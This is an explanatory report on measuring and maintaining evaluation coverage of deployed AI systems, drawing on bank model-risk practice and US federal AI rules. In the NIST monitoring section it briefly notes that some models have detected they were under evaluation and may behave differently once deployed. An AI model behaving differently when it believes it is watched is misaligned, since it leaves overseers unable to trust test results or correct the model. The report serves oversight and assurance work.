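# How organizations make sure their deployed AI systems are evaluated enough

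## What evaluation coverage is and what keeps it up

Banks, hospitals, government agencies and software companies run a growing number of AI systems. US federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the 2023 figure (Ho, Martin and Tagal, *The Law of Evaluation*, 2026). Some of these systems sort documents, while others screen travellers or help decide who receives a benefit. An organization that relies on such a system has to keep checking that it works and does no serious harm, because the system, its users and its circumstances change.

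Evaluation is the empirical part of that checking. People run a system on chosen tasks, or measure it in use, and compare the results with a standard. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong, how badly and how probably. Evaluation tests whether those failures occur, how often and under which conditions. For example, a bank assessing the risks of a lending model might note that it could treat two groups of applicants differently. To evaluate the model, the bank would run it on applications from both groups and measure the difference.

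Evaluation coverage is the share of an organization's deployed AI systems, versions, uses and risks for which it has current evaluation evidence deep enough for the decision at hand. Regulators mostly don't specify how much coverage is required. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but El Filali and Bedar note that it offers little further guidance. The voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends documenting test sets and metrics but sets no threshold for "sufficient". So an organization has to work out its own figure, and it can get very different figures from the same records.

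### Four dimensions of coverage

The most basic measure of coverage is how many systems have been evaluated at all. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, meaning software that plans and acts over several steps with the help of tools. It reports agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them, and no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Developers may have run tests that they have not published, so the true gap is probably smaller. But nearly all of the 30 agents run on one of three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and buyers may mistake the model developer's tests for tests of the whole agent, when they cover only one component.

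Coverage also depends on which risks the tests address. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in common benchmarks by the large-scale risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of the questions, almost all of them about hallucination and bias. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accounted for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. Question counts are a crude measure, since a few thousand good questions on weapons may be more informative than a hundred thousand near-duplicates on hallucination. But the paper found no questions on AI research and development, one of the listed capabilities, and better questions on other topics can't fill that gap.

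Evaluations can also go out of date, because a test result applies to one version of a system in one setting. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a system that evaluators assessed under restricted access may carry different risks once someone connects it to stronger tools, offers it to other users or moves it to another institution. A test's age is therefore a poor guide to whether its result still applies. A two-year-old result may still hold if the system and its use haven't changed, but even last week's result no longer applies once the vendor replaces the underlying model.

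Depth is the hardest of the four to count. Ho and colleagues compare the usual methods by when they take place, how long they last and how much they cover. Benchmarks are short and narrow and come before deployment. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers somewhat more but is just as brief. Audits come later and cover more, but happen only occasionally. None of these methods can show that a system caused an improvement, because that requires a control group. In a randomized trial in Colorado, staff who handled benefit claims liked an AI tool that helped them gather facts, and results improved on the historical baseline, but the trial did not show the time savings that its designers had expected. A satisfaction survey would have been deep enough to decide whether staff would use the tool, but not whether it was worth buying to save time.

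Tests for dangerous capabilities can establish only a lower bound on what a system can do, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). If evaluators fail to find a capability, the system may still have it. What they find depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. Two firms can both record "tested for cyber offence" when one spent an afternoon prompting the model and the other spent a month on expert work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes capability evaluations as "almost ubiquitous" but varying greatly in rigor.

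### One firm, two figures

Suppose a firm runs 100 AI systems and recognizes five risk areas, say accuracy, security, privacy, discrimination and misuse. That makes 500 system-risk pairs. The firm has evaluated 95 of its systems in some way. It has tested 300 of the 500 pairs, but 90 of those tests predate the system version now in use, which leaves 210 pairs with current evidence.

The firm can truthfully report coverage of 95%, and it can truthfully report coverage of 42% (210 of 500).

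The 95% figure shows whether the evaluation team has reached nearly every part of the business. A manager can use it to send people first to the five systems that nobody has tested, but not to justify keeping any of the other 95 running, since a system is counted even if its only test was a privacy test three versions ago.

The 42% figure is useful for decisions about the testing program as a whole, such as its budget and staffing, and it gives a board grounds to ask for more testing or fewer systems. The remaining 290 pairs lack current evidence. Of these, 200 need a first test, which someone may have to design, and 90 need a repeat, which usually takes less work.

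Even the lower figure is little help in judging any particular system. The 210 current results could be concentrated in 42 systems with current evidence in all five areas, or spread out so that every system lacks at least one area. Deciding whether to release or retain a system requires that system's own five entries. The 42% also depends on all 210 tests having been deep enough for the decisions that rest on them. If a third of them were too shallow, coverage drops to 140 of 500, or 28%.

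Then there is the matter of treating all pairs alike. A tool that summarizes meetings for twelve employees and a chatbot that advises two million customers about medicines each contribute five pairs. It makes more sense to give each pair a weight, for example its exposure (how many people or transactions the system affects) multiplied by its severity (how bad a failure would be). Weighted coverage is then

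(sum of the weights of pairs with current, adequate evidence) ÷ (sum of all weights).

Suppose ten of the 500 pairs carry half of the total weight, and the other 490 share the rest equally. A firm with current evidence for 210 pairs would report 42% coverage on the plain count. Its weighted coverage would be about 70% if those 210 include all ten of the heaviest pairs, but only about 21% if they include none of them.

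The same reasoning applies inside a single test. High average scores can hide a small class of errors that lead to irreversible actions, according to *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding which requests a language-model system should handle alone and which it should pass to a person. To address this, it proposes sampling test cases from real use and deliberately adding sets of high-severity cases.

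The weights come from risk assessment, which is partly judgment, so a firm can improve its coverage figure by understating the severity of whatever it has not tested. Multiplying severity by exposure can also give a low weight to a catastrophic failure in a system that few people use. To avoid overlooking such failures, a firm can keep a separate list of the most severe pairs that lack current evidence, regardless of exposure. Coverage is the right target only once people start to depend on a system. For systems still in early development, El Filali and Bedar recommend small, imperfect test suites because large faults show up quickly.

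### Why testing before release is not enough

A firm that tested everything thoroughly before release would not stay at 100% coverage, and some of its evidence would be weaker than it looked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in real use. The report cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also cannot think of every use in advance.

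The fullest account of what has to happen after release is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). It gives several reasons why laboratory tests fall short. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out much of what users do. The same input can produce different outputs at different times. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

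Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from outside government, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. (They give the total as over 250, but the three figures sum to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The participants already cared about the subject, and their remarks come from notes, not recordings. The report is therefore good evidence of the difficulties practitioners meet, but it doesn't show how common each one is. The only figure that bears on this is second-hand. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organizations actively monitored AI in production, and only 9% of small firms did.

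From this material the NIST team drew six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operations: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and are the outputs clear and of high quality?
- Security: where is the system open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the laws, standards and rules that apply to it?
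- Large-scale impacts: what wide downstream effects does it have on people?

The list is useful mainly because organizations measure what is easy to measure. US Customs and Border Protection uses an automated system to select travellers and cargo for inspection. Ho and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security reported the system as "over target" on every performance measure, including uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of narcotics seized. None of the measures concerned accuracy or false positives. Workshop participants knew this problem well and called it the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys where the light is best. Human factors also made up a larger share of their discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that research has neglected the area.

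The participants raised questions about cadence but did not agree on answers. One asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. Others asked whether to evaluate on a schedule or in response to events, and how often to repeat an evaluation. A paper in the review adds the question of when to stop, for instance once a more powerful model has replaced the old one.

Participants said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and even more so when a person has to review the output, so some organizations avoid it. They also said that qualified staff are hard to hire. One participant warned that an organization without them can end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", which is arguably worse than knowing that it hasn't checked its systems.

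Incentives often discourage evaluation. Participants said that customers have no reason to pay extra for monitoring unless they see its value, that organizations gain little by reporting incidents, and that the habit of moving fast persists even where mistakes have serious consequences. Internal rules meant to protect people can also delay studies of whether a system harms them. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from human-subjects review.

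Rao and colleagues document these problems but do not prescribe a solution. In August 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft that offers a four-stage method for organizations to build evaluations around their own objectives.

### Six mechanisms, and how each fails alone

In practice, coverage depends on a few simple organizational arrangements. Most large organizations have some of them, and problems usually come from the ones they lack.

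An inventory is the list of AI systems in use, and it supplies the denominator for coverage. NIST's risk framework asks organizations to keep one. If the firm in the example had overlooked 20 systems, it would have 600 pairs, and its coverage would be 35% instead of 42%. Systems are easy to overlook because, as participants in the NIST workshops mentioned, some employees use AI through personal accounts and some ordinary commercial software includes AI features. Even when a system is on the list, it may not be evaluated. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that could affect people's rights, but Ho and colleagues found none of them in the department's 2025 evaluation plan, which was supposed to set its priorities for evaluation and did not mention AI at all. Other offices may have tested some of the 26.

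Triggers turn the list of systems into evaluation work. A trigger is an event or interval that makes a new evaluation due, such as a new model version, a new group of users, an error rate above a set level, or the passing of twelve months. Outdated tests like the firm's 90 accumulate when versions change and no trigger fires. Triggers depend on the inventory, because nobody is alerted when an unlisted system is updated. They also make evaluations due faster than they are finished, so a firm that adds triggers without adding testers will mostly get a longer backlog of evaluations that are due but unfinished.

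Monitoring, the measurement of a system while it is in use, detects changes that nobody wrote a trigger for, such as customers starting to ask a billing chatbot for medical advice. It also reveals escapes, which are faults that evaluation missed before release, and analysts can use these to estimate statistically how many more remain. It is weak at catching rare and severe failures, which may leave no trace in the data until the first one happens. Someone also has to respond to what monitoring finds, and one workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had been detected.

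At a launch review, named people judge the evidence and decide whether to release a system or an update. Without such a review, evaluators can do excellent work that changes nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that accurate results may lose out to other priorities. The reviewers need to be capable of effective challenge, which means they have the knowledge, independence and authority to change the decision. *The Watchtower Imperative* makes the much stronger claim that developers who evaluate themselves are structurally incapable of ensuring safety because they profit from release. The conflict of interest is real, but how much damage it does depends on whether anyone inside the organization can block a launch.

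Organizations can bring in outside reviewers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for such reviewers that covers both how an organization built a system and what the system does, partly because many organizations lack the capacity to design their own. They have tried it on two systems so far, so the evidence is early. Any reviewer also needs access to the system. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product whose terms forbade any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. If the clause had stayed, reviewers there could have considered only what the vendor chose to supply. A launch review also covers a system only once, on the day of the decision, so triggers and monitoring have to cover everything afterwards.

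Spare capacity is staff, computing power and time left unassigned so that an unplanned evaluation can start without displacing a planned one. Managers tend to cut it because it looks like waste in quiet months. Without it, each urgent test delays a scheduled one, and coverage falls where nobody is watching. Many organizations never had spare capacity in the first place. The US Treasury, with over 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people who work full time on evaluation of any kind, according to Ho and colleagues. The amount an organization needs depends on how unevenly work arrives, and it can estimate that amount with queueing theory.

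Finally, a stop rule sets in advance the condition under which use, release or training halts, who halts it and what permits a restart. Without one, the firm faces no immediate consequence for its 290 uncovered pairs, and the systems keep running while they wait to be tested. The rule depends on nearly everything else that keeps coverage up. Someone has to be monitoring to learn that the condition has been met. If there is no spare testing capacity, a halted system stays off until a tester is free, and the people who need it will press for a waiver, which is a recorded decision to let it run without the required evaluation or safeguard. A few waivers are probably unavoidable. If the firm granted one for each of the 290 pairs, the rule would not halt any of those systems, though the waivers would at least record who had accepted the risk.

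## Banks: model inventories and independent validation

Banks kept lists of their statistical models and had independent staff check them long before they used generative AI. They use these models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and work out how much capital they need, and a faulty one can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. For fifteen years, the main American text on controlling that risk was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a looser text that leaves out generative AI, but the 2011 version is the better starting point because it describes the whole cycle in more detail.

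### How the 2011 system works

The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A model can do damage if it contains errors, or if it is sound but people use it for something it was not built to do. Misuse can begin long after release, for example when a bank applies an old model to a new product, so much of the system concerns models already in use.

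Banks start with an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired. Business lines may keep their own lists, but one named party has to maintain the list for the whole firm. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, any exceptions to policy and the people responsible for it. It also includes the dates of past and planned validations and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry.

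The bank then decides how closely to examine each model. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the effort to match the model's complexity and its effect on the business, but they did not prescribe risk tiers. Banks usually match the effort by sorting models into tiers and validating those in the top tier most thoroughly and most often.

People who neither built the model nor have a stake in the result should validate it before its first use, or at least critically review the validation. They examine the theory, data and assumptions behind the model. In sensitivity analysis, they change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs move by a plausible amount. They also compare the model's forecasts with actual outcomes, including outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. This last check is called back-testing, and its best-known use is on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate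 of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank sets its daily VaR at the 95% level, losses should exceed it on about one trading day in twenty, which is 12 or 13 days a year. If there are many more such days, the model is understating the risk, and if they come in clusters, it is probably adjusting too slowly when markets change.

When validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. When there isn't enough data to validate a new model properly, the bank has to record this, tell users and senior managers, and add other controls. Risk-control staff may also grant a temporary exception from the usual validation, which this report calls a waiver. It should come with safeguards, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on how the bank uses the model until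 then.

Monitoring starts on the day the model goes into use. Staff check the data feeds, log every change to the code and compare the model's estimates with those of a benchmark model. They also count overrides, cases in which an employee sets aside the model's answer. A high override rate is often a sign that the model needs revising. At least once a year, the bank reviews each model to decide whether the existing validation is still good enough. This review can be short and simply confirm earlier work. A new validation is due after a material change to the model, and under the guidance it is also good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval.

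These practices depend on effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC say requires incentives, competence and influence. Validators need a reason to look for faults, so their pay and appraisals should depend on the quality of their reviews. They also need enough technical skill to find faults and enough standing to get them corrected. People who use a model every day know it well, but they are a poor substitute for validators because they seldom question results that favour them. Internal auditors then check whether the inventory is complete, validations happen on time and validators are able to report unfavourable findings.

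### One model from entry to overdue revalidation

Banks do not usually publish their validation backlogs, so the bank in this example is invented. It has 400 models and develops a new one that estimates the chance that a small business will default on a loan within a year. In March 2023 the head of small-business lending, the model's owner, enters it in the inventory. The model will help decide a fifth of the bank's lending, so the bank puts it in the top tier, which requires a full revalidation every two years.

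Two validators spend several weeks on the model. They find very few restaurants in the development data, and in July they approve the model on condition that loan officers assess restaurants by hand. The inventory lists that restriction and the next validation date, July 2025. The annual review in July 2024 finds no problems, but hardly any of the loans are a year old by then, so the bank has few outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

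In the spring of 2025, monitoring shows that loan officers are overriding the model on 15% of applications, up from 6%. That should bring the revalidation forward, but the bank has just bought a competitor, and the validators are busy with its models and miss the July deadline. The head of model risk could withdraw the overdue model, but loan officers would then have to assess every application by hand. Instead, the head of model risk grants a 90-day exception, during which a senior officer must approve any loan above $500,000.

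The validators finish in October. The model had forecast that 2% of the 5,000 loans the bank made in its first year of use, or 100, would default within twelve months, but 145 did. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so the result is about four and a half standard deviations above the forecast. Defaults are not independent, since a downturn hits many firms at once, so the validators also check a credit bureau's model, which had forecast 140 defaults. The bank recalibrates its own model and ends the exception.

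Senior managers are supposed to report regularly to the board on significant model risk and on compliance with policy. The guidance does not say which figures to use, but the dates and findings on file supply the obvious ones. If 30 revalidations fall due each quarter, the board of this bank might see the following in 2025:

| | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revalidations finished on time | 27 of 30 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
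| Backlog at end of quarter | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| High-severity findings still open | 8 | 8 | 13 |

The small-business model is one of the nine that missed their date in the third quarter and one of the twelve in the September backlog. A board could easily accept a backlog of only 3% of 400 models, but it would probably be more concerned if it knew that one of the twelve was helping to decide a fifth of the bank's lending.

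Open findings rise from 8 to 13 in the last quarter, as the backlog shrinks, because the validators reached the overdue models and found problems with them, not because the models got worse. A board that watched only the number of findings would have been most comfortable in September, when the bank knew least about the condition of its models.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives it traded from London. The press called one of the traders the London Whale because his positions were so large. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened, including how the bank approved a value-at-risk (VaR) model.

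In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit for several days and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The traders could have reduced their positions, but the office pressed for quick approval of a new VaR model it had been developing. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take on more risk. In May the bank withdrew the model, went back to the old one and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

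The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. JPMorgan's own task force, which reported in January 2013, found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates where the developer had meant to divide by their average. Since the sum is twice the average, the result was half what it should have been, and markets looked calmer than they were. The reviewers knew that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, and nobody followed up. The task force saw some evidence that pressure from the office had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook such flaws.

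SR 11-7, less than ten months old at the time, already advised banks that change a model to run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual results. That test might well have caught the error, but the reviewers did not compare the two models because they reasoned that the new one was more sophisticated and so would be more accurate. Simple back-testing would also have had a good chance of catching the error. If daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank sets its 95% VaR at half the proper level, losses exceed it on about a fifth of trading days instead of a twentieth. Over 60 trading days, that is about 12 days instead of the expected three.

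Blaming the losses on the model would go too far. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisories in the first four months of 2012, and managers who let those pass might have ignored an accurate VaR figure too. Still, it is fairly clear that internal validation failed. The reviewers were formally separate from the developers and had found a real fault, but they lacked the influence, or perhaps the will, to withhold approval until the office fixed it.

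### What the European Central Bank found

Evidence from the euro area is a better guide to how often internal validation falls short than one famous failure. Banks there may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, provided that supervisors have approved the models. A model that underestimates risk lets a bank hold less capital, so banks have an incentive to use one. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors noticed that banks' models were producing different results for reasons unrelated to risk. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began reviewing the models, mainly through on-site inspections.

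The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 investigations at 65 banks, which held over 85% of the assets of the banks the ECB supervises directly. Inspectors covered nearly all the approved models for market risk and for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a trade defaults. There were too many models of ordinary credit risk to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending and those whose performance was most concerning.

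The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 29 per investigation, and rated about 30% of them severe. In portfolios of loans to households and small firms, 95% of the investigations that looked at "loss given default" (the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults) produced at least one severe finding on it, compared with 67% of those that looked at the probability of default.

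Every investigation of counterparty credit risk models found problems with validation or governance, and in 60% of cases these were severe. A separate review of how banks organize their modelling, mostly for credit risk, found many problems in how the internal validation function was set up and how it did its work.

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but often with restrictions. Of 253 supervisory decisions, 74% contained at least one limitation, such as a ban on using a model for certain portfolios. The ECB estimated that these limitations and the model changes it approved would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets (assets multiplied by factors that reflect how risky they are) by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount covered by the inspected models. A bank's main capital ratio (its highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) fell by 0.71 percentage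 points on average, with a median fall of 0.51 points.

Bank validators should not be blamed for all 5,800 findings. The ECB attributed some to past differences in how national authorities interpreted the rules, or to requirements that had been unclear. It also tended to select weaker credit models, so the rates would probably be lower in a random sample. Validators may have already raised some of the findings but lacked the influence to get them fixed. Even after allowing generously for all this, the change in capital is too large to dismiss. These were approved models at large banks with their own validation functions, and outsiders who spent time on site still found serious problems in most of the areas they examined.

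The ECB's follow-up is also worth copying. More than 40% of the corrective orders gave the bank between 12 and 18 months to correct the model. Where a fault had led a bank to hold too little capital, the ECB immediately imposed a limitation or a more cautious calculation. As a rule, it lifted a limitation only after confirming that the bank had carried out the linked orders.

### Does validation turn into paperwork?

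Critics argue that this kind of system rewards documentation, so banks get better at producing it over time. They say a validator who writes 80 careful pages and recommends minor changes meets the deadline, satisfies the auditors and avoids conflict, while one who blocks a profitable model faces opposition.

There is some truth in this. The 2011 guidance calls for documentation at nearly every step, from the choice of data to the reasons for overrides. After the European review, the ECB often ordered banks to document, analyse and justify their approach better in areas where the rules let them design their own. It was more likely to order a change to the calculation itself where the rules were more prescriptive. JPMorgan's reviewers did write down the problem with the spreadsheets and a plan to fix it.

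The Federal Reserve and OCC chose to judge validators by what they change. They say a bank can demonstrate its validators' influence by pointing to cases in which it altered a model, or its use of one, because of validation. They also say independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and that separate reporting lines only help to support it. A board member can apply this test without technical knowledge by asking for a list of the models that the bank changed, restricted or rejected last year because of what validators found. The invented bank could list its restriction on restaurants and its recalibration, while JPMorgan could have listed only an automation plan that nobody checked.

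This is a good but incomplete answer. Validators who know that changes are being counted can pad the list with trivial ones, and a bank with sound models will legitimately have a short list. The list is more convincing when outsiders periodically inspect some of the same models and find little that the validators missed.

### The 2026 revision and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge, validation before first use and monitoring. It drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation depend on the model's purpose, how often the model changes and other practical factors. It no longer describes regular reports to the board. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks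 with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

Banks may now only need to identify the models they consider immaterial and watch whether those models become important. This partly addresses the complaint about paperwork and could free validators for the models that matter. The new text also accepts that a bank may use a model before validation is complete because of an "urgent business need", which looks riskier. JPMorgan's investment office would surely have claimed such a need in January 2012. The text recommends controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring, but it does not mention the deadline that the 2011 version attached to exceptions.

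The guidance mentions generative AI only in a footnote. The Federal Reserve calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance, which still covers other kinds of AI model. Banks are to use their general risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell does not read this as an exemption, since supervisors' ordinary expectations still apply. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, complains that bankers have to resolve the hard questions about agents on their own. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

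A bank could still apply the 2011 cycle to a general-purpose language model, and parts of it would work well. It makes sense to limit a chatbot's use, count overrides and have a fallback plan in case the vendor withdraws the product. Both versions of the guidance also cover models bought from vendors. Under the 2011 text, the bank should obtain evidence of how the vendor built and tested the product, and should still validate its own use of it. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank can rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

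These substitutes are weaker for a language model than for a credit score. In sensitivity analysis, a small change in the input should cause a small change in the output. That is easy to check when the input is a borrower's income, but there is no obvious scale for how much a reworded question should alter an answer. Outcomes analysis works for a credit score because the bank can later see whether the borrower defaulted. No later event shows whether a summary of a contract was good, so someone has to read the contract and grade the summary, which is slow and partly a matter of opinion.

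The inventory also becomes harder to keep. SR 11-7 assumes that a model has a stated purpose against which people can judge it, but a bank may use one language model to summarize contracts, draft letters to customers and write code. Each use needs its own validation and its own inventory entry, and some employees will start new uses without reporting them.

The bank also does not control when the vendor updates a general-purpose model or retires an old version, although under the 2011 guidance only approved people should be able to alter a model's code, and the bank logs each alteration. A contract that fixes the version for a year or two gives the bank some time to prepare. But when the version changes, all 40 validations fall due together, and a validation team sized for a steady flow of work will not finish them before the vendor retires the old version.

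## US federal agencies: a rule to stop using untested AI

US federal agencies have a stricter rule, at least on paper, than banks, which can let a model run under an exception if they miss its revalidation date. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of safeguards, including testing, to any AI that affects people's rights or safety, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance". In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which kept the stop rule and moved the deadline to 3 April 2026.

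The agency that would have to stop using an AI system also decides whether the rule covers that system. Agencies' actions around the 2026 deadline give some idea of how much this matters.

### Which uses the rule covers

The 2024 memo applied to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. In 2025 OMB merged these into one category, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, their health and safety, or their access to services and opportunities such as housing, credit, jobs and public services. Effects on critical infrastructure and valuable government assets also count. The definition can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

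OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreigners who want to enter the country, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can still decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, usually because the AI's output is not a principal basis for what the agency does. This can be hard to judge. For example, if software ranks visa applications by fraud risk and an officer reads the ranking alongside the file, the ranking's influence on the decision may depend on how much time and care the officer takes.

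The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the required practices.

### What agencies have to do

OMB requires an agency to test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on the public, and a schedule for reassessing it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. A named official sees those comments before signing to accept the risk. If the vendor won't share its code or model, the agency can query the service and study the outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back.

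Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train the people who operate it and keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where feasible. It also has to let people appeal and send feedback.

The two memos differ most on repeat testing. In 2024 OMB required a human review at least once a year and after every significant modification, and each review had to include new tests in real conditions. In 2025 it asked for "periodic" review "where feasible", on a schedule each agency sets. The Federal Reserve dropped its annual review for banks a year later. OMB kept a good definition of a significant modification, which is a change to the system or its context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Under that definition, a new group of users alone can trigger a reassessment.

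### The stop rule, clause by clause

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB, not renewable | None |
| Who can exempt a use on OMB's list | The agency's Chief AI Officer, who reports it to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Who can grant a waiver | The Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer |
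| Repeat testing | At least yearly and after significant modifications | Periodic, where feasible |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited and certified |

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". It can resume use once it has fixed the problem, but must give up the system altogether if it cannot reduce the risks properly. OMB does not name the official who has to order the stop.

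An agency can keep using an AI system that doesn't meet a requirement if its Chief AI Officer waives that requirement. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the requirement would increase risk overall or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Unlike exceptions under the old banking guidance, which had a deadline, a waiver has no end date, but the officer must certify every year that it is still valid.

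An agency can also exempt a system from the rule by running it as a pilot. The pilot has to be limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer has to certify it, and people should be able to opt out when possible.

Finally, the agency can decide that the use is not high-impact, in which case none of the practices apply. For uses on OMB's list, an official must submit this decision in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it. OMB can ask to see the decision.

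Agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, with a summary and justification of each waiver and each decision to exempt a listed use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out a procedure for publishing waivers but none for exemptions. It requires answers about safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Most of the questions are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has conducted pre-deployment testing. None covers the test results or which version of the system was tested, so even a complete answer gives readers little information about how thorough the testing was.

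OMB checks compliance through the inventory, through periodic reviews and by asking for documents. The memo provides for no outside inspection and no penalty.

Under the first memo, OMB had already granted one-year extensions for 206 AI uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). Those extensions would have expired by December 2025, but by then every agency had until April 2026 under the new memo.

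### What agencies reported for 2025

The latest consolidated inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105% growth since 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. Government Executive started from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' percentage implies about 2,130. The lower number is probably the first tally for 2024, which lacked several departments.

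Part of the growth is better reporting. NASA went from reporting 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had begun to include research and development. The total also leaves out a lot of everyday AI, because OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents and generating code, unless a particular use is high-impact.

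Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses, or 12%, as high-impact. Nearly half of those belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, counted what agencies reported about each safeguard for these 445:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
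| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

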